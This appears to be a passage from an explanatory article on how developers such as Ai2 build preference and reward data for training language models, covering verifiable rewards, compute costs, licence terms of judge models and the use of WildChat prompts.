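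Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in commercial developers' latest models isn't public. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a judge. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with g. A developer asks a model for the poem once with the rule and once without it, then labels the poem that follows the rule as better. A short program can check whether a poem follows the rule, but it can't assess the poem's quality.

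Developers can also use such checks directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* uses these checks:

- For maths, a program compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
- For code, it runs the model's program against a set of tests.
- For precise instructions, such as a word limit, it checks each condition in the prompt.

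These methods cover about 80% of the 104,869 prompts that Ai2 used to train its reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The other 20% are general chat prompts. Qwen3 32B scores the answers to these, comparing them with a reference answer where one exists.

The gains from reinforcement learning come mostly on tasks where a program can check the result. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo that answers directly, it raised the score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, from 23.3 to 57.9, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. When Ai2 trained a smaller model on precise instructions alone, the model followed them better but did worse on AlpacaEval. Mixing in the chat prompts prevented that drop, so the judge model's rewards seem to have protected qualities that the programs couldn't check.

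A reward based on a check is only as reliable as the check. For several of Ai2's coding datasets, models wrote the tests, and Ai2 ran them on solutions also written by models. It kept only the problems whose solutions passed more than 80% of their tests, and dropped the tests that failed. Such tests can miss faults that the model didn't cover, such as delivery dates that go wrong when the clocks change.

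These rewards reduce the need for human labels but require a lot of computing. Ai2 used 28 machines to train its largest reasoning model, and 20 of them only generated answers. If each machine had eight chips and each of the 750 training steps took 1,000 seconds, which Ai2 describes as typical, the run took about 47,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, it cost roughly $120,000, which would buy between 12,000 and 120,000 human comparisons.

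### Other companies' models and terms

A developer that replaces human raters with a judge model usually depends on the company that made the judge. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and ratings count as output. OpenAI can also raise its prices or withdraw the model.

The models that write the answers come with their own licence terms. The model card for *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B DPO* lists Meta's licence for Llama, Google's terms for Gemma and a licence for Qwen. Anyone building a product on Tülu therefore has to check the terms of three companies other than Ai2.

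Open-weight models reduce this dependence. Ai2 ran Qwen3 32B on its own machines. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, released the model under a licence that allows commercial use and doesn't restrict training on its answers. Alibaba can't take back a copy Ai2 has downloaded, but it can stop releasing new models. *Olmo 3* notes that few models make their full reasoning available, which left Ai2 with few sources of preference pairs for its reasoning model.

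Training on output from another company's model can also pass on that model's habits and opinions. When Ai2 collected example answers for Olmo 3, it removed those whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values or contained too many Chinese characters. It also removed answers that mentioned other developers, since a model trained on them might identify itself as another developer's model. Filters like these miss any trait that developers haven't thought to check for.

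### The people behind the judge and the prompts

Judge models are trained partly on human judgements, which OpenAI gets from both raters and users. A developer that pays a cent for a GPT-4o label is in effect reusing some of those judgements, which is much cheaper than collecting them again. But somebody has to collect new ones when tastes change or people use models for new kinds of task.

Geng and colleagues' method doesn't need anyone to judge the pairs, but it works only where a larger model is reliably better. Larger models make fewer mistakes in maths, so their answers are a useful guide there. They are a less reliable guide to whether a user who is panicking about a presentation should get a blunt answer or a sympathetic one.

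Ai2 also needed realistic prompts, and many of these came from users. About 40,700 of the 200,000 prompts in the reasoning model's preference data are from WildChat. When Ai2 trained the older OLMo 2 on example answers, adding WildChat data raised its AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the seven other kinds of data it tried, including maths, code and safety, raised the score above 6.8. Because WildChat supplied answers as well as prompts, the gain reflects the value of the whole conversations.

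WildChat's users aren't typical, however. In a sample of 57,819 prompts for general chat, Ai2 found 1,284 mentions of a character called Natsuki and 1,243 of another called Monika, both from the same video game. It kept at most ten prompts per character, and limited WildChat to 35% of the preference data for the version that answers directly. Ai2 says in a footnote that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would have set the same limit.
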